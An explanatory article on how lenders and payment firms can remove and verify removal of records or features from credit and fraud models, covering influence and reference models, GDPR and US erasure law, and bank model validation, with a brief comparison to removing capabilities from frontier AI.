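# Verifying data erasure in financial models, and what it suggests for removing capabilities from AI

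## What does it mean to remove something from a financial model?

Data erasure in a financial model is the removal of information from a statistical model that a lender or payment firm uses to make decisions about people. Lenders build these models from the records of past customers to estimate whether a new applicant will repay, and payment firms do much the same to estimate whether a transaction is fraudulent. A firm may later have to remove something because a customer asks it to erase her data, a rule forbids it to consider an attribute such as sex, or a regulator orders it to destroy a model it built on unlawful data. Verification means showing someone else, such as the customer, an auditor or a court, that the information has been deleted from the firm's database and no longer affects its decisions.

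Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, face a related problem. A developer may want to remove a model's ability to help with a dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen, and then needs a way to show that the ability is gone. Financial models are much simpler, so it is easier to say exactly what removal would mean.

### From past records to a score

A credit model is built from two snapshots of the same people's credit files. In *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*, the American credit-scoring company FICO describes taking the snapshots 24 months apart and labeling each person a good or bad payer according to what happened in between. The model uses the earlier snapshot to predict the label. For its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), the Federal Reserve obtained the files of 301,536 people from TransUnion, a credit-reporting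 agency, with 312 summary variables such as the age of a person's oldest account, and measured how people had paid over 18 months.

Logistic regression turns such inputs into a probability by weighting them and adding them up. If $p$ is the probability of default and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the inputs, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k.$$

Training finds the weights $b$ that make the outcomes in the past records most probable. Suppose the weight on a recent missed payment is 0.7. Since $e^{0.7}$ is about 2, a recent missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default, raising a 5% chance of default to about 9.5%. The lender usually converts the result into points, with more points for lower risk. Each past borrower's record slightly affects every weight, so no single part of the finished model contains one person's record.

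Gradient-boosted trees work differently. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions until each one reaches an end point, or leaf. In an example from FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), an applicant with a credit score of at least 700 who uses less than 80% of her available credit lands in a leaf that means approval. Boosting adds many small trees together. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, write the prediction for applicant $x$ as

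$$f(x) = f_0 + m_1(x) + m_2(x) + \dots + m_T(x),$$

where $f_0$ is a starting estimate, typically the average outcome in the training data, and each $m_t$ is a tree that corrects the errors left by the trees before it. The value in each leaf comes from the past borrowers who fell into that leaf.

Both kinds of model are widely used. Logistic regression was the industry default by the 1990s and still is in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Tree-based models are the usual choice among banks that have moved to machine learning. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. These banks mainly used tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and used neural networks mostly for fraud. The supervisors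 chose banks that already reported using AI, so we can learn little from the sample about lenders that use only scorecards.

A fraud model learns from transactions that turned out to be fraudulent or legitimate, and it has to work much faster. The slides from the same workshops, ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), describe models that raise real-time alerts for human investigators to follow up. According to the slides, none of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning after deployment, so whatever the training data put into the model stays there until somebody refits or replaces it.

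### What may have to go

Record erasure means removing one person's data, and possibly its effect on a model trained on it. The next section covers how far the law requires removing that effect. Feature removal means stopping a model from using an attribute, such as sex or a past default on a debt, for everyone. The firm keeps all its customers' records but deletes that attribute's column from the data. Model destruction is a cruder method in which the firm deletes the trained weights or trees, along with any copies, so it does not have to work out which data shaped which part of the model.

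Capability removal means making an AI model unable to perform a type of task. Its target differs in kind from that of record erasure. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers on language models have blurred the two by calling both "machine unlearning". They would keep that term for cases where somebody can list the training data to be removed and compare the resulting model with one that never had that data. A demand that a model stop helping people make bombs comes with no such list. Someone first has to make a policy decision about whether the ban covers only step-by-step instructions or also some ordinary chemistry.

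A developer can properly erase records from a model without removing a capability. For example, a credit model that no longer reflects one defaulter should still be able to predict default. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on mathematical reasoning examples without authorisation and now has to remove them. The model might stop answering the questions in that dataset but keep the general skill it learned from them. Under their definition, it is allowed to keep that skill only if a model trained on the remaining data would have had it anyway.

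### Influence and the reference model

Whether an item affects a model is a question about a comparison. Influence is the difference the item makes, measured against the model that would exist without it. That other model is the reference model: the firm takes the same training procedure and the same data minus the item, and trains from scratch. If $D$ is the full training data, $z$ is one borrower's record and $f_D$ is the model that results from training on $D$, then the influence of $z$ on the prediction for some applicant $x$ is

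$$f_D(x) - f_{D \setminus z}(x).$$

Brophy and colleagues make the same comparison but measure the change in the model's error on a chosen example, while this section uses the change in the model's prediction.

For example, one leaf of a single decision tree might hold 50 past borrowers, 5 of whom defaulted, so the tree predicts a 10% chance of default for any new applicant who lands there. One of the five defaulters asks the lender to erase her data. A model trained without her data would have 4 defaulters among 49 borrowers in this leaf and would predict 4/49, or about 8.2%. Her influence on the prediction is the difference, about 1.8 percentage points. If the lender declines everyone above 9%, new applicants in this leaf are declined when her record is included and approved when it is not.

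Suppose the lender deletes her row from its database and does nothing else. The prediction stays at 10%, because the tree stores that number and has no link back to the 50 rows that produced it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap between deleting stored records and erasing their influence on a model.

The size of the effect depends on which borrower is removed and how many borrowers are in the leaf. If one of the 45 borrowers who repaid had asked for erasure instead, the prediction would have risen slightly to 5/49, or 10.2%. In a leaf with 5,000 borrowers and 500 defaults, removing one defaulter lowers the prediction from 10% to 9.98%, which no applicant would notice.

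The example also assumes that the tree's questions stay the same, but retraining can change them. When Brophy and colleagues removed single records and retrained boosted models, the structure of the trees often changed in small but significant ways. The lender's retrained model might split applicants at different thresholds and have no leaf that corresponds to the old one. In a boosted model, a change in one tree also affects later trees, because each tree corrects the errors of those before it. Changing the number in one leaf to 8.2% would then only approximate the reference model.

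Some training procedures involve chance, so two runs on the same data can give slightly different models. The reference is then a distribution of possible models. Machine unlearning changes a trained model to resemble the reference model, usually without full retraining. When training involves chance, unlearning has to produce models with the same distribution as the reference, or one close to it.

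The comparison also works for a feature, since the lender can train a reference model without that column. But other inputs may carry much of the same information, so matching the reference model does not show that the feature has stopped affecting the results. For a capability, there may be no reference model to train, because nobody can say exactly which data to leave out.

### Three kinds of evidence

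A lender can do the most for a borrower whose record is erased by training the reference model and using it. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) calls retraining from scratch without the record the most convincing way to remove the record's influence from a model. But the borrower cannot watch this happen, so she, or someone acting for her, has to rely on evidence.

Process evidence consists of the logs, code, data records and sworn statements that show what the firm did. In the leaf example, it would include the training file with 49 borrowers in the leaf, the code that fitted the tree, and proof that the firm now uses the new tree to make decisions. An auditor could run the code on the file and check that the result is 8.2%.

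Behavioural evidence shows what the model does afterwards. The simplest test is to submit an applicant who lands in the leaf and check whether the answer has moved from 10% to 8.2%. A more elaborate one, membership inference, uses a model's outputs to estimate whether a given record was in its training data. Behavioural tests are appealing largely because they often need no access to the firm's systems. But Xue and colleagues cite work in which the same model passed one test of unlearning and failed another, and they warn that a provider could present only the results that suit it.

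A mathematical guarantee puts a limit on how far the changed model can be from the reference model. One common form, which Yoon and colleagues set out, requires that for every set $S$ of possible results

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model in } S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{reference model in } S] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta$ close to zero, any given result is at most about 1.1 times as likely from one as from the other. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) goes as far as to build a certificate of this general sort into the definition of an unlearning algorithm, on the ground that test results are helpful but not enough alone when privacy is at stake.

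Inspecting a model's parameters can't by itself prove that a record was removed. Under the definition in the 2019 paper *Machine Unlearning*, the owner need not retrain the model if it can show that the model could have come from training without the record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that this definition is too weak. Different datasets can produce the same parameters, so a firm might meet the definition without changing the model.

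The leaf's prediction of 10% could come from 5 defaulters among 50 borrowers or from 4 among 40. Suppose the lender does remove the defaulter but, in the same refit, adds a new customer who also defaulted and lands in the same leaf. The prediction is then exactly 10% again. An auditor who looks only at that number will suspect the lender even though it complied, because the result is the same as if it had removed nothing.

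Thudi and colleagues conclude that a firm can only make an auditable claim about its procedure. It can show that it ran an algorithm that was designed to remove the record and is open to outside inspection. This is a strong argument for evidence about the procedure, but they also found that a training log can be forged. A firm could take the log of a neural network's training, replace the batches that contained the unwanted record with others that have nearly the same effect, and produce a plausible history in which the record never appears. A log that the firm wrote itself is therefore weak evidence of removal if the firm wants to cheat. A mathematical guarantee needs outside checking too, because it covers only the algorithm on paper and somebody still has to confirm that the firm ran it.

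### Why finance is a useful place to look

For many financial models, the firm can build the reference model. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, collected 19 public datasets on credit default, the largest with 266,482 rows. An ordinary computer can fit a logistic regression or a set of boosted trees to a table of that size in minutes. Lenders' own data can be much bigger (one score in the Federal Reserve's report was built from about 15 million credit files), but refitting is still routine. A researcher can therefore remove a record by some shortcut, retrain the model without that record, and compare the two results. A frontier model would be far too expensive to retrain in full for this comparison every time someone requested a removal.

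Not all financial models have this advantage, and it may be shrinking. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model with about 7 billion parameters at the payments company Ant International. In an online trial from June to October 2026, it ran beside boosted trees that the company refits periodically, and cut the overall loss rate by 37.88% relative to them. A gap that large gives a firm good reason to accept a model that is harder to retrain. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports that a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, also serves credit decisions for over 100 million users.

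Another new type of model could make record erasure easier. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 credit default datasets and found that models someone else had already trained on large collections of tables performed best on average. Such a model keeps its parameters fixed and reads the lender's past records as input each time it makes a prediction. Deleting a row from that input therefore removes its effect on the next prediction without retraining, provided the lender has not also tuned the model on its own customers' data.

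Financial firms also find out how their predictions turn out. Liashkov and colleagues note that the outcomes a deployed credit model trains on take months or years to mature. Once they do, a lender that has damaged its model by removing something will see the effect in the repayments. The lender can use repayments to check the model's accuracy, but not to verify erasure. Repayments can show that 8.2% was a better estimate than 10%, but not which borrowers the estimate came from.

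Large banks already have people whose job is to challenge model developers' work. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, calls this "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get a model changed. The guidance is not binding, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI.

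## What must lenders erase, and does the duty reach trained models?

The defaulter in the leaf example can ask a European lender to erase her data, but the lender may be entitled to refuse, and the law requires it to keep some of her records. If the lender does erase her row, it may also have to do something about the 10% prediction that the row helped produce. The law on stored records is fairly detailed, but there is little law on trained models, and it supports two readings.

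### Grounds and exceptions

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, but only on certain grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities sit, reviewed how organisations apply the right. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds:

- the firm no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for
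- the person withdraws her consent, and the firm has no other legal basis
- she successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing
- the firm processed the data unlawfully
- another law requires the firm to erase them
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent

Lenders often process applications without relying on consent. They can do so because they need to in order to make a contract, or because they have a "legitimate interest" that the applicant's own interests don't outweigh. The applicant has a right to object to processing based on legitimate interest, but not to processing based on the contract. If she objects, the lender has to show compelling reasons to continue.

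Even if a borrower has a valid ground for erasure, one of five exceptions may apply. They cover freedom of expression; legal obligations and public tasks; public health; archiving, research and statistics; and legal claims. Lenders will mostly need the ones for legal obligations and legal claims. The statistics exception probably doesn't cover credit models, because recital 162 of the GDPR describes statistical work as work whose results aren't used to make decisions about particular people, and lenders build credit models to make such decisions.

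Anti-money-laundering law exempts much of a bank's data from erasure requests. Under the EU's 2015 directive, a bank must keep its identity checks and transaction records for five years after the customer relationship ends, and member states can add up to five more. A new EU regulation keeps the five-year period when it takes effect in July 2027. But the directive also bans commercial use of data that a bank processes only for anti-money-laundering purposes, and the EDPB says the exception covers only data the firm needs to meet the obligation. A bank can therefore be required to keep a customer's records in its compliance archive but remove them from the table it uses to train credit models, once it has no other reason to hold them there. One firm in the EDPB's review did not make this distinction and applied the longest retention period for any of its activities to all of them.

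### Three people who ask for erasure

The first is a loan applicant who never became a customer. Malta's data protection authority ordered a motor insurer to erase the data of someone who had only asked for a quotation, because no law required the insurer to keep it. Someone who only asked a lender for a quote could make much the same argument. A declined applicant has a weaker case, because she might challenge the decision and the lender would need her file to defend itself. The lender may also want her file for modelling. It never finds out whether the people it declined would have repaid, so a model trained only on accepted borrowers is skewed. The lender would be relying on legitimate interest for this use, and she could object to it.

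Suppose a former customer repaid her loan two years ago. The bank must refuse to erase her identity checks and transaction records for at least three more years, but it has no similar duty to keep the marketing profile it built from her spending. The law firm Bird & Bird points out that a company may also have to keep a former customer's data if she needs them for a legal claim. The GDPR calls this restriction: the company stores the data but otherwise mostly stops using them. Restriction should also keep her data out of the next training run.

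The third person has a fraud marker, a note in a lender's files or a shared database that links her to suspected fraud. If she disputes the marker, she can have it restricted while the lender checks it. If it turns out to be wrong, the lender has to correct or erase it. If it is well founded, she probably won't get it erased, because the GDPR's recitals recognise fraud prevention as a legitimate interest and the lender may need the record for a legal claim. If the lender used a wrong marker as a label when it trained a fraud model, the model has learned to classify transactions like hers as fraudulent. Correcting the marker in the database doesn't change this until the lender refits the model.

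### SCHUFA and discharged debts

The EU Court of Justice applied these rules to credit data in December 2023, in joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22. The cases concerned SCHUFA, a private German agency that sells credit information to banks and other clients. When a German court discharged an insolvent person from their remaining debts, the public insolvency register kept a record of the discharge for six months, but the credit agencies' code of conduct let them keep it for three years.

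The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that credit agencies may not keep information about a person's discharge from debt for longer than the public register does (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). A discharge is meant to let someone re-enter economic life, but agencies were still counting it against them. After six months, the person's interests outweigh the public's interest in the information, and the agency must delete it as soon as possible. According to the legal news service JD Supra, the credit agency SCHUFA could not rely on legitimate interest to justify the longer storage, so the storage was unlawful, which is itself a ground for erasure.

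The Court left the German court to decide whether SCHUFA could hold a copy during the first six months. Even if it could, SCHUFA would have to erase the data if the person objected, unless it showed overriding grounds.

The judgment covers records in a database. If an agency had trained a scoring model on several years of discharges, some more than six months old, it would have to delete the old entries and stop using them in new scores. The Court's summary does not address whether the agency would also have to retrain the model.

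Later cases have addressed other questions. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) covers C-203/22, in which a mobile operator refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach its result. Such an explanation could help people find out that an agency is still using a record it should have deleted, but it would not tell them whether their record shaped the model that scores other people. C-40/25 concerns the credit information company CRIF and the passing on of data, and the EDPB listed it as pending in February 2026.

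### Time limits in the United States

US federal law gives people no general right to make a lender erase their personal data. The closest law is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which stops credit-reporting agencies from reporting most negative items after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. For a debt that a lender has written off or sent to collections, the seven years start 180 days after the borrower first fell behind. The limits don't apply to reports for loans of $150,000 or more, which include many mortgages.

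These limits apply only to what an agency may put in a report, so an agency can comply while keeping the old item in its archive. But if an agency can't verify a disputed item, generally within 30 days, the Act requires the agency to delete or correct it. Neither rule mentions models trained on an item while the agency could still lawfully report it.

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives consumers a right to deletion, but it exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. This exempts most of what a bank knows about its retail borrowers, and a separate exemption covers much credit reporting. The bank itself is still subject to the state law, so the right can apply to people who only browsed its website, or to small-business owners who applied for a business loan, because the federal law covers only personal and household finance.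 Even then, the right covers only information the firm collected from the consumer, and it has exceptions for legal obligations. Federal rules also require lenders to keep most consumer credit applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the outcome.

An American borrower therefore usually has no right to demand that a bank remove her old loan record from its training data, however the law ends up treating trained models.

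### Is a trained model personal data?

Article 17 covers personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a trained model contains no such information, the erasure duty applies only to the database. Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether trained models contain personal data, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that it depends on the model.

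The EDPB says that information from training records may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though the records themselves aren't stored there. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain such data, intentionally or not, by querying the model. An authority has to consider all the means that the firm or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The firm has to supply the evidence, which can include its efforts to limit the personal data used in training and the results of attacks on the model.

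This test concerns whether someone can extract information from the model, not whether a record influenced it. The defaulter's record moved the prediction in her leaf from 8.2% to 10%, but an outsider who sees only "10%" learns nothing about her. A logistic regression with 20 weights fitted to 300,000 borrowers is even less likely to reveal anyone. Models like these could well count as anonymous even though every borrower influenced them slightly.

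The lender is better placed than an outsider to work out whether she defaulted. Suppose it deletes her row but keeps the old tree, which stores the number of borrowers in each leaf along with the prediction, as tree software commonly does. The leaf shows a 10% default rate among 50 borrowers, or 5 defaulters. The lender's remaining data show 4 defaulters among 49 borrowers, so the missing borrower must have defaulted. If the lender's log of erasure requests shows whose row it removed, the lender has recovered the fact it was supposed to erase. This method may not work once several people have left the same leaf, and a lender would have little reason to try it. An authority might decide that it isn't a means "reasonably likely to be used", but the example shows that a simple model isn't automatically anonymous.

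Other financial models would be less likely to pass the test. A decision-tree leaf with very few borrowers can come close to recording one person's outcome. Some new tabular models take past borrowers' rows as input at every prediction, so they depend on a stored copy of personal data, which clearly falls under Article 17. The EDPB also mentions membership inference. If a model was trained only on accounts in collections, correctly inferring that someone was in the training data would reveal that they had an unpaid debt.

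Credit models raise a further difficulty that the EDPB's wording doesn't resolve. The EDPB says that a model's outputs should not relate to the people whose data trained it, and notes that firms often build models to make inferences about other people. But banks repeatedly score their existing customers, many of whom are in the training data, and each score relates to the customer. Since the score comes mainly from the current data that the bank feeds in, the sensible interpretation is probably that it counts against the model only if it reveals something from the training record.

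### Two readings of the duty

On the narrow reading, a lender that grants an erasure request deletes the person's rows but leaves the model alone, because the model's weights describe borrowers in general and the person's contribution will disappear when the lender next refits. Hamburg's data protection authority made a similar argument about language models in a July 2024 discussion paper, saying that they do not store personal data. The EDPB rejected that as a general rule, but part of its opinion supports the narrow reading. If a firm trains a model unlawfully but then anonymizes it and can demonstrate that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, so the earlier breach should not affect its later use.

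On the broad reading, the firm also keeps the person's data in the model, in a form that is harder to read. The EDPB gives this reading some support too, stressing that the legal definition of personal data is wide and that information can relate to someone even when its encoding hides the connection. If the model is not anonymous, the right to erasure can apply to it.

The broad reading is strongest when the training itself broke the law, because regulators then have powers that don't depend on an individual's request. According to Odia Kagan, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, the measures available under the opinion range from fines and temporary limits on processing to erasing the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by another law firm, includes an order to retrain the model. A lender that can refit a scorecard in minutes would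 struggle to argue that retraining it is disproportionate. Destroying the model would be a much bigger step, though South Korea's privacy regulator took that step against Alipay.

A common practical objection to the broad reading has little force for most credit models, because the lender can leave out the person's row and train again. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that the right to object becomes "largely theoretical" after training, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution. That is a reasonable point about large language models.

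Under the EDPB's test, the narrow reading seems right for an ordinary scorecard and an ordinary request. The lender would still need evidence that its model is anonymous, which may not be possible for a large neural network or a tree model whose leaves each hold few borrowers. Under either reading, the legal test is not whether a record influenced the model, so a European lender could comply fully with Article 17 while a borrower's record still affects other people's scores.

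California has tried to answer the question by statute. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's privacy act so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. This could let consumers demand deletion from models as well as databases, or it could cover only models that can reproduce information about the person making the request, such as a chatbot that recites her address. A credit model outputs personal information, because a score is an inference about someone, but it describes the current applicant rather than the people whose data trained the model. The broader reading would make almost every scoring model personal information, which seems more than the legislature needed to deal with chatbots. The question will seldom arise for consumer loans because of the exemption for bank data.

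### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing parts of the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The member states agreed their position on the data rules on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. Parliament and the Council must then negotiate with each other and the Commission, so the current GDPR still applies.

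The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes an amendment under which data that someone could use to identify an individual would not necessarily be personal. That would have made it easier for firms to call a model anonymous. The member states kept the existing definition.

They did add a rule on pseudonymised data, meaning data with names replaced by codes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that such data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify the people it describes. For example, a lender might sell coded loan files to a company that develops its own credit score. If that company could not identify the borrowers, it might not have to erase their data. But a contractor that builds a model on the lender's behalf would still be subject to the GDPR.

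The member states' text would also allow firms to rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI models. Cornelißen reports that people would have the right to object to any processing for AI, whatever the firm's legal basis. A successful objection is a ground for erasure, so a borrower whose lender relies on contract might gain a route to erasure that she doesn't have today. The reports on the text don't describe any rule on what a firm must do about a model it has already trained.

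Sensitive data, such as health information, are a partial exception. A bank's transaction records can easily contain such data, for instance in payments to a clinic. A firm that finds leftover sensitive data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The firm could then comply while the data remained in the model, so an auditor would have to check what the model reveals.

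### How firms handle erasure in practice

The EDPB's 2026 review suggests that many organisations still struggle to erase ordinary records. Thirty-two authorities contacted 7,943 organisations, of which 764 responded. Most of the authorities rated compliance as average. The sample is a poor guide to lenders because more than half of the answers came from public bodies, each authority chose whom to contact, and most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Finance was one of the better-represented sectors, but the main report does not give separate results for it.

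Half of the authorities that responded on this point raised concerns about back-ups. Many organisations had no procedure for them and waited for the next back-up to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that altering a back-up is sometimes unwise, but says that the organisation must then keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the system. For a lender, restoring a back-up could return the defaulter's row to the training table, and the next routine refit would train the model on it again. Going back to an older version of the model would also restore the row's influence, even with no change to the database.

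Several authorities also found organisations that anonymised data badly instead of deleting it. Some only masked part of a record or replaced a name with a code, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Proper anonymisation would satisfy the law but leave the borrower's influence on the model unchanged. If the lender removes everything that could identify her from her row and keeps the rest, the leaf still holds 5 defaulters among 50 borrowers, and full retraining gives 10% again.

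The main report does not discuss trained models. It recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and it praises systems that automatically record proof of deletion. Such a record would prove that a lender had deleted a row from its database, but it would not show which version of the training data produced the model now in use.

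## What do banks check when they validate a model?

A bank that has deleted the defaulter's row may still be running a model that predicts 10% for her leaf. The bank's validators, who review models that other staff have built, are best placed to notice. They can see the training data and the code, and they can get a model changed. But their job is to check whether the model performs as expected, and a model can perform well while still reflecting a record or feature that the bank was supposed to remove.

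### The US guidance

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. The new guidance isn't binding, but supervisors can act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The agencies wrote it mainly for large banks, but it may also matter to smaller banks that rely on many models or complex ones.

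Besides generative and agentic AI, the guidance excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. For example, a rule that blocks every payment from a customer with a fraud marker is not a model under the guidance, so validators may never look at it. If the bank erases a wrong marker from its main database but the rule reads an old copy, model validation is unlikely to catch the mistake.

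Each bank decides how closely to check each model based on how much the model matters to its business. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. One erased record hardly matters by that definition, since it might change one leaf's value by 1.8 percentage points and cost the bank nothing.

One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), that bulletin had an appendix on compliance issues. The new guidance has no section specific to credit scoring.

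### Reviewing the design

Validators review a model's "conceptual soundness", which covers its assumptions, the choice of data, how the developers built it and the tests they ran. They can easily spot a feature that the bank forgot to delete, because the column will be in the list of inputs. They are much less likely to spot a single record. To judge whether the data suit the model's purpose, they will look at which loans and years the data cover, and one row among 300,000 won't stand out. To find it, they would have to compare the training file with the bank's list of erasure requests, a step the guidance does not mention.

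The agencies also suggest comparing the model with other models, which is close to comparing it with the reference model. If the validators trained a second model in the same way on the same data minus the defaulter, it would predict 8.2% for her leaf, and they would see that the two predictions differ. But validators usually want a benchmark that works differently, to expose weaknesses in the method. Its predictions will then differ from the first model's for many reasons, and one missing borrower will be among the least important.

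### Explaining a score

For models that are hard to interpret, the agencies mention interpretability measures as another way to review the design. A common one is feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. Shapley values, a popular method, come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 past borrowers and its model uses two inputs: whether a borrower recently missed a payment, and whether she uses most of the credit available on her cards.

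| Past borrowers | Number | Defaulted | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 750 | 15 | 2% |
| Missed payment only | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| High card use only | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Both | 150 | 30 | 20% |

The model's average prediction is 5.2%. It predicts 20% for a new applicant with both marks against her, and the bank wants to know how much each input contributed to the extra 14.8 percentage points.

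The method adds her inputs one at a time. With only the missed payment included, it fills in card use from the past borrowers, 20% of whom have high use, so the average prediction is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. With only her card use included, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%.

When the missed payment comes first, it raises the prediction from 5.2% to 12%, or by 6.8 points. When it comes second, it raises the prediction from 7.2% to 20%, or by 12.8 points. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 9.8 points. Card use adds 2 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its value is 5. The two values add up to 14.8. In general, for two inputs,

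$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1,2) - v(2)\big],$$

where $v$ is the average prediction when the method knows only the inputs in the brackets. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so software for larger models takes shortcuts.

Now suppose the bank has to stop using missed payments, so it deletes the column and retrains the model. Of the 200 past borrowers with high card use, 32 defaulted, so the new model predicts 16% for our applicant. Missed payments get no attribution, because the model has no such input. Card use now gets 16 − 5.2 = 10.8 points, more than double what it had before, mostly because three-quarters of the people with high card use had also missed a payment. A validator who compares the two sets of values has a reason to investigate, but one who sees only the new set will find a model that relies on card use, which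 is ordinary.

A validator can learn even less about an erased record from Shapley values, because they divide a score among the applicant's own inputs, not among the past borrowers whose records trained the model. If the bank removes one of the 30 defaulters in the last row and retrains the original model, the prediction falls from 20% to 19.5%, and the two Shapley values fall by about 0.2 points each. Nobody could tell from those numbers that the bank had removed a borrower's record.

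Explanation tools also have to describe the model correctly. In 2022, FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford's business school published tests of tools from seven technology companies, plus some open-source tools, on credit models of varying complexity. One test checked whether changing the inputs that a tool identified as reasons for a rejection changed the model's prediction. Some tools reliably identified inputs that mattered, but none was best for every purpose. This helps a lender that has to give a declined applicant its reasons, but it doesn't help much with removal, because a tool can describe a model's inputs accurately without showing what those inputs stand in for. A developer can also build a model that misleads such tools.

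### Comparing predictions with outcomes

In outcomes analysis, the bank checks whether about 10% of the people the model gave a 10% chance of default defaulted. If the results differ too much from the predictions, the bank may adjust the model or build a new one.

This check is unlikely to detect that the defaulter's record is still in the model. Suppose the true default rate in her leaf is 8.2%, as the reference model estimates. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the bank would need about 2,000 new borrowers in that leaf to tell 8.2% from 10%, and it had only 50 there when it trained the model. If the true rate is instead 10%, the model that still contains her record will score better in outcomes analysis.

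Outcomes analysis can also pass a model that uses a substitute for a deleted feature. In the card example, the retrained model predicts a 16% default rate for everyone with high card use. If new borrowers resemble the old ones, 16% of that group will default, and the model will look accurate. But it overstates the risk for those who have never missed a payment, 4% of whom default, and understates it for the rest. The bank would see this only if it kept the deleted column and split the results by it. A validator should be suspicious when a model loses no accuracy after the bank deletes a useful feature, but a model like this can pass outcomes analysis.

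Ongoing monitoring repeats such comparisons while the model is in use to detect changes, such as a new type of customer or a shift in the economy. It won't detect an erased record's influence, because that influence stays constant between refits. Monitoring is more useful for detecting a botched feature removal. If the bank stops supplying a column but leaves the old model running, the model will receive blanks instead of numbers, and its scores will probably shift enough for someone to ask why.

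When a bank finds a problem through monitoring, it may respond with an overlay, a correction to the model's output. An overlay could lower the leaf's 10% to 8.2% without changing the tree. Applicants in that leaf would then get the same decisions as under the reference model, but the defaulter's record would still influence the underlying model.

The bank might also go a long time between validations, because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies let each bank decide how often to validate. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. A bank that refits a model in a hurry to comply with an erasure order could plausibly claim this exception.

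### British and European expectations

UK supervisors define model risk more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) lists breaking the law and damaging a firm's reputation among the possible consequences of a bad model. The principles took effect in May 2024 for UK banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These firms must assess themselves against the principles at least once a year, and a named senior manager is responsible for the overall framework. A complex rule that isn't a model but has a material effect on business decisions may also need some of the same checks, so a UK bank is more likely than a US bank to review the fraud-marker rule.

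Under the British principles, developers should make sure that their use of data complies with privacy law. A validator could rely on this to ask whether a training file contains people whose data the bank should have erased. The principle is harder to apply when an erasure request arrives after training, because the bank may have complied with the law when it built the model. Validators could consider the request at the next revalidation, though the Prudential Regulation Authority expects revalidation to be less detailed than the first review.

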